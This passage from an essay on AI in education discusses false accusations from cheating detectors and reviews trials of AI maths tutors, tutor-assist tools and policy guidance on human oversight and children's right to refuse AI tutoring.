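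The case shows why exam monitoring needs good records and a working complaints procedure as well as accurate software. A student can't see other people's login data, so she can't show by herself that the software treats some faces worse than others. When the burden of proof shifted to the university, it had to produce the data it held.

Such software is clearly high-risk under the Commission's draft, with one questionable exception. If a supervisor already suspects a student and uses AI to confirm or dismiss the suspicion, the AI may be exempt because it only improves a completed human activity. But a supervisor with a vague suspicion may treat the software's report as proof. The accusation would then rest largely on an AI system exempt from the high-risk rules.

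AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a piece of text, probably face even fewer restrictions when schools use them on homework. The draft excludes plagiarism checks on homework and essays from the high-risk use that covers detecting cheating, because they don't involve live monitoring during a test. The same reasoning seems to cover detectors. Yet students in England who don't disclose AI help with coursework could lose an entire A level or GCSE, as Ofqual's head warned in Tes' *Ofqual* (2026).

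Even a detector that is rarely wrong about honest work can lead a university to accuse many honest students. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 80% of those written with banned AI help and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These assumed rates are fairly favourable to the detector.

| | 5% of essays break the rules | 1% of essays break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Essays that break the rules | 500 | 100 |
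| Of these, flagged | 400 | 80 |
| Honest essays flagged | 95 | 99 |
| **Share of flagged essays that are honest** | **19%** | **55%** |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns. When cheating is rare, most of the essays it flags are honest, because honest essays far outnumber dishonest ones. A student who honestly writes 30 essays over a degree has a 26% chance of at least one false accusation (1 − 0.99³⁰), if the errors are independent. They may not be. If the detector reacts to a particular way of writing, fewer students would face false accusations, but those who did would face them repeatedly.

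In a dispute that the OIA summarised in July 2025, an MBA student used an AI detector's result to argue that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation. The university denied it. The OIA thought it reasonable to trust the marker's description of the marking over the detector's result.

Universities should apply the same standard when a detector flags a student's essay. They can ask the student how they wrote the essay, look at drafts and notes, and discuss the argument in person before deciding whether to bring a case. An honest student who kept no drafts and gets nervous in interviews could still struggle to prove their innocence, so the university should have to prove cheating with evidence other than the detector's score.

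## AI tutors and the agency of learners and teachers

A university wants to admit the right applicants and a court wants to make the right bail decision, so both can judge an AI system largely by its results. A maths teacher who sets an equation, by contrast, already knows the answer and wants the student to learn to solve equations, which takes the student's own effort. A tool that supplies the answer can improve the homework while leaving the student less able to do the next piece alone.

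Human agency is harder to protect in education because students' choices about AI can limit the choices they have later. A 15-year-old who copies an answer from a chatbot has chosen how to use AI. But a student who never learns algebra can't check the chatbot's algebra later, and so has less choice about whether to rely on it. Trials of AI tutors therefore need to measure what students can do after the tool is taken away.

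### A Turkish school with and without GPT-4

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind. In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a large high school in Turkey had four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

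The groups differed only in the help they had during practice:

- **Control:** students used their textbooks and notes.
- **GPT Base:** students could also use a chat program much like ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.
- **GPT Tutor:** students used the same model, but with instructions to give hints and hold back the answer. Teachers also gave it the correct solution to every problem and a list of common mistakes.

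The working paper, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the control group's averages and the estimated effect of each program. Converted to marks out of 100, they come to:

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. It passes the joint accuracy test applied to admissions officers, because students got more practice problems right with it. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no significant effect on exam scores, though the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of three marks to a gain of two. Its safeguards prevented most of the harm, but students did not clearly learn more than they did with a textbook.

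GPT Base was also often wrong. When the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it answered correctly only 51% of the time. These errors don't seem to explain the poor exam results, because students did not do clearly worse on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get logically wrong. Bastani and colleagues think students did poorly mainly because they used the program as a crutch. If so, more accurate models won't solve the problem, and may make copying more tempting.

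The students misjudged how the tools affected their learning. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam. It is hard for people to make an informed choice about a tool when they don't notice its main drawback.

The trial can't separate the effects of GPT Tutor's two safeguards, the hints and the teachers' solutions. Dolan (2026) points out in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that the trial covered one subject in one school, over a short period when chatbots were still new. Students also had an unusually good reason to copy, because practice marks counted towards their grades.

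### Gains that last, and losses

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, counts 52 papers with causal evidence, up from 20 in March, but still cautions against generalising from them to American schools as a whole.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports one of the more encouraging results, from a trial of ordinary chatbots. In the trial, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On a test straight afterwards, without AI, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others. A week later, it was still 3.9 points ahead and wrote better essays unaided. The students who had used AI also estimated its average effect on their scores fairly accurately, unlike the Turkish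 students.

Students who asked the AI to explain things kept their advantage, but those who had it write for them did not. This fits the Turkish result, but it is weak evidence by itself because only 9% of AI users, probably fewer than ten people, mainly had it do the work, and because students chose for themselves how to use it.

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) compared a purpose-built AI physics tutor with a well-designed class at Harvard, and the tutor roughly doubled learning gains on an immediate test. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), students who revised for GCSE science with an AI platform scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual, enough to move a median student to about the 63rd percentile. However, 31% of the students never took the final test, and more of these were in the control group. In a five-month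 Python course in Taipei, every student had an AI tutor, but an algorithm chose the order of problems for only some of them. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn*, this raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations. These students learned more because an algorithm controlled what they practised next, so better learning doesn't always come with more choice.

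In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) reports that the University of Maryland's provost asked the researcher Jing Liu to test an AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add it to their courses. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* found that, among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 36th percentile. Activity on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations, and first-generation students seemed to lose most. With only 30 professors, differences between them could have affected the size of the estimate. Testing first was still a good example of human-in-command oversight, because the university could decide against the assistant before most of its students depended on it.

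### When students ignore the tutor

Students may also not bother to use a tutor that withholds answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. In randomly chosen grades, students who were behind in maths spent their existing remedial sessions on the practice website Khan Academy, where they could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as earlier research would predict for the same website without AI.

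The students were free to ignore the AI tutor, Khanmigo, and most of them often did. Nearly all of them (96%) tried it at least once, but the typical student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to make students want an AI tutor's help. More than 6,000 middle-school students used a practice platform with or without an AI tutor, and some had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Under this rule, copying one answer achieves little because the student still has to solve the next question. The rule alone produced no clear gain on a test a week later. Adding the AI tutor to the rule raised scores on the first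 exercise students had practised by about three percentage points, but this gain was only marginally significant.

Teachers can also create a reason to practise. Barshay describes Goblins, a website where teachers in Arizona chose problems for their own students. Half of 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week, which is unusually wide use for educational software. These students did better in a year-end test than similar students who practised less, though they may have been more motivated to begin with.

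### AI that advises the teacher

Another approach leaves a person in charge of the lesson. Tutor CoPilot advises a human tutor and never writes to the student. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested the system with 783 paid tutors and 1,013 students in grades three to six from a district in the southern United States. The students were behind in maths and had online chat sessions with whichever tutor was free.

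The researchers gave the tool to about half the tutors, chosen at random. When a student made a mistake, the tutor could press a button to see three suggested replies. The tutor could edit one, ask for more, pick a different teaching strategy or ignore them all.

Students passed the short test at the end of the lesson in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the tool, compared with 62% of sessions with other tutors. The pass rate rose most among lower-rated tutors, from 56% to 65%, and it rose from 61% to 68% among less experienced ones. Tutors with the tool asked students to explain their reasoning more often and gave generic praise less often. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year.

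Wang and colleagues estimate that using the tool in a session raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points. Having access to it raised the rate by four, so tutors seem to have used it in only about three sessions in ten. End-of-year test scores did not rise significantly, but the trial was poorly suited to detecting a gain because it lasted just seven weeks and students kept switching between tutors with and without the tool.

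A trial with 193 Turkish teachers had nearly the opposite result. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes how researchers gave some of them an AI assistant, which the teachers used mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams. After ten weeks, these teachers' students found lessons less enjoyable and less interesting. Average exam scores didn't change, but scores fell among students whose teachers had been weaker to start with.

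AI helped the weakest tutors most in the Tutor CoPilot trial and hurt the weakest teachers' students in the Turkish trial. One plausible reason is that the two tools replaced different parts of the job. Tutor CoPilot offered several replies to a student's mistake, and the tutor had to choose between them while the student waited. The Turkish assistant produced finished material that a teacher could hand out without reading. The researchers didn't observe the lessons or analyse the material, so this remains a guess. Teachers in the control group could also use other AI tools.

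In a system between these two, AI writes to the student and a person checks every message. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Expert tutors accepted 74.4% of the AI's 3,617 drafts without change and later found five factual errors. After this supervised AI tutoring, students got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

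Longer-term benefits are less certain. Eedi's *Launched* announced a second trial to look for gains on a standardised assessment. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) appears to cover that trial. It reports that Eedi's AI tutor matched human tutors at helping in the moment but did not raise standardised test scores.

### What guidance asks for

UNESCO's 2023 guidance recommended a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI in the classroom. In 2024, UNESCO added two AI competency frameworks, with 12 competencies for students and 15 for teachers. Both begin with a human-centred mindset, which includes understanding that people should control AI and take responsibility for how they use it.

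The European Commission's 2022 guidelines for educators turn the seven requirements for trustworthy AI into questions for schools. The questions on human agency and oversight cover whether the teacher's role is clear, whether teachers can step in, whether there are safeguards against over-reliance, and whether learners can opt out if their concerns go unresolved. The opt-out question goes further than the expert group's checklist.

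The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* warns that general-purpose chatbots can improve students' work without improving their learning, and describes tools with a clear teaching purpose as more promising. England's Department for Education revised its product safety standards for generative AI in January 2026. These standards come closest to a specification, and they now cover students' cognitive development as well as harmful content and privacy. The department expects developers to limit how much thinking a student can hand over to the product.

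The EU's AI Act adds little for tutors, because its duty of human oversight generally doesn't cover software that only gives feedback for practice.

### From principles to features

Required attempts are the simplest safeguard. The tutor doesn't respond until the student has entered an answer or a line of working. Students can still type a random number, so this works better with a rule such as requiring three correct answers in a row.

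The evidence on delaying answers is mixed. GPT Tutor's hints avoided most of the harm that GPT Base did, but *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found that university students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor did better in an exam than those who first had to read on their own. In the Eedi trial, 44% of the tutors' edits adjusted the pace, often because the AI kept questioning a student who had already understood or was losing patience. A sensible compromise would be to give two hints, then a full worked solution, then a similar problem with no help.

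Prompts that appear after mistakes offer help to students who don't ask for it. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default. Students lose a little choice because they no longer decide when to seek help, but they keep most of it if they can close the window.

Teacher dashboards need to separate what students do with help from what they do alone. In the Turkish trial, a dashboard of practice scores would have shown the GPT Base classes 14 marks ahead of the control group, shortly before they scored five marks below it without help. Having students answer one question without help at the end of each session would have shown the teacher the problem. A dashboard that shows every message a student types is less attractive, because students may stop admitting what they don't understand.

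Teachers should also have **the option to refuse**. They should be able to choose the problems, switch the AI off for a lesson, and take over a conversation. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes a mentoring system that never substitutes its own answers for the student's and has rules for passing safety concerns to a person.

### Oversight under pressure to save money

Even a complete set of features doesn't determine how a school uses an AI tutor. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports the discussions at a workshop of researchers in Germany and calls oversight "a necessary but insufficient condition" for human agency. A teacher could approve every message from an AI tutor while the student only copied. Oversight can even reduce agency if it means constant monitoring or rigid rules. Viberg and colleagues add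 three other sources of agency: AI that complements people's abilities, people with the skill and motivation to question it, and institutions that design its use together with teachers, students and parents.

They also warn that pressure to cut costs may push schools towards full automation. In the Eedi trial, tutors accepted three-quarters of the drafts unchanged, and hardly any drafts had factual errors. The tutors changed the other quarter mostly to adjust the pace or tone, which an accuracy check would miss. A manager who saw only the acceptance and error rates might conclude that the tutors were unnecessary, but the trial did not test what would have happened without them.

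Oreopoulos and Low put Khan Academy with Khanmigo at about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars and raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. If tutoring cost $3,000 per student, a school could buy the software for 200 students for the price of tutoring one. Each of the 200 would gain roughly a quarter as much as the tutored student, so the software would look like far better value. The cost is this low partly because the remedial sessions and the teachers who ran them already existed. The trial did not test what happens when a school buys the software and cuts those teachers.

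Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that the government plans to provide AI tutors for disadvantaged students in England, although researchers warn that the evidence is lacking. The study it covers found AI tuition fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human teaching, according to Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*. An AI tutor may still be much better than no tutor, and many of these students have no tutor now. The risk is that AI tutors become a reason never to offer these students human ones, while wealthier families keep paying for human tutors.

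Viberg and colleagues accept that automation can increase agency, even without a person checking every output. If AI writes the first round of feedback, teachers could spend the time saved helping students use that feedback. Whether teachers can do this depends on the timetable and budget, which they seldom control.

### Children's limited power to refuse

Adults can usually stop using a tool they dislike, but children have to attend school and the teacher sets their work, so a child who refuses to use an AI tutor may also be refusing the lesson.

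Data protection law gives children only limited help. Under the GDPR, where an online service relies on consent to use personal data, children can give it themselves from the age of 16, or as young as 13 in countries that have chosen a lower limit. Below that age a parent decides. But state schools often don't rely on consent, because it means little when the school has so much power over the pupil. They can usually treat the processing as part of their public task, in which case a family can object but the school doesn't have to ask first.

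Parental consent has limits. A parent may agree because everyone else has, or refuse something the child wants and would benefit from. Viberg and colleagues add that parents could themselves lose influence if AI takes over homework help. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in matters that affect them, and to have those views given weight according to their age and maturity. A school could follow this by letting a 14-year-old choose between hints from an AI and a worked example, while making that decision for an eight-year-old and watching how the child gets on.

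People can't refuse an AI they don't know about. The students in the first Eedi trial consented to take part, but Oreopoulos and Low note that the platform presented the tutor to them as human, even when AI had drafted the messages. This may have made the comparison fairer, since students might have behaved differently if they had known AI was involved. Doing this routinely in schools would conflict with the European guidelines, under which people should know when they are dealing with AI.

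To have a real option to refuse an AI tutor, students also need a decent alternative. In the trial of the three-in-a-row rule, half the students used the same platform, with the same videos, problems and worked solutions, but without the AI. They did at most slightly worse on the test a week later. A school could offer that version to anyone who asked, without requiring a reason or lowering their marks. If AI tutors improve, students who refuse them will miss out on more, and schools will need to offer them more time with a teacher to keep the choice fair.
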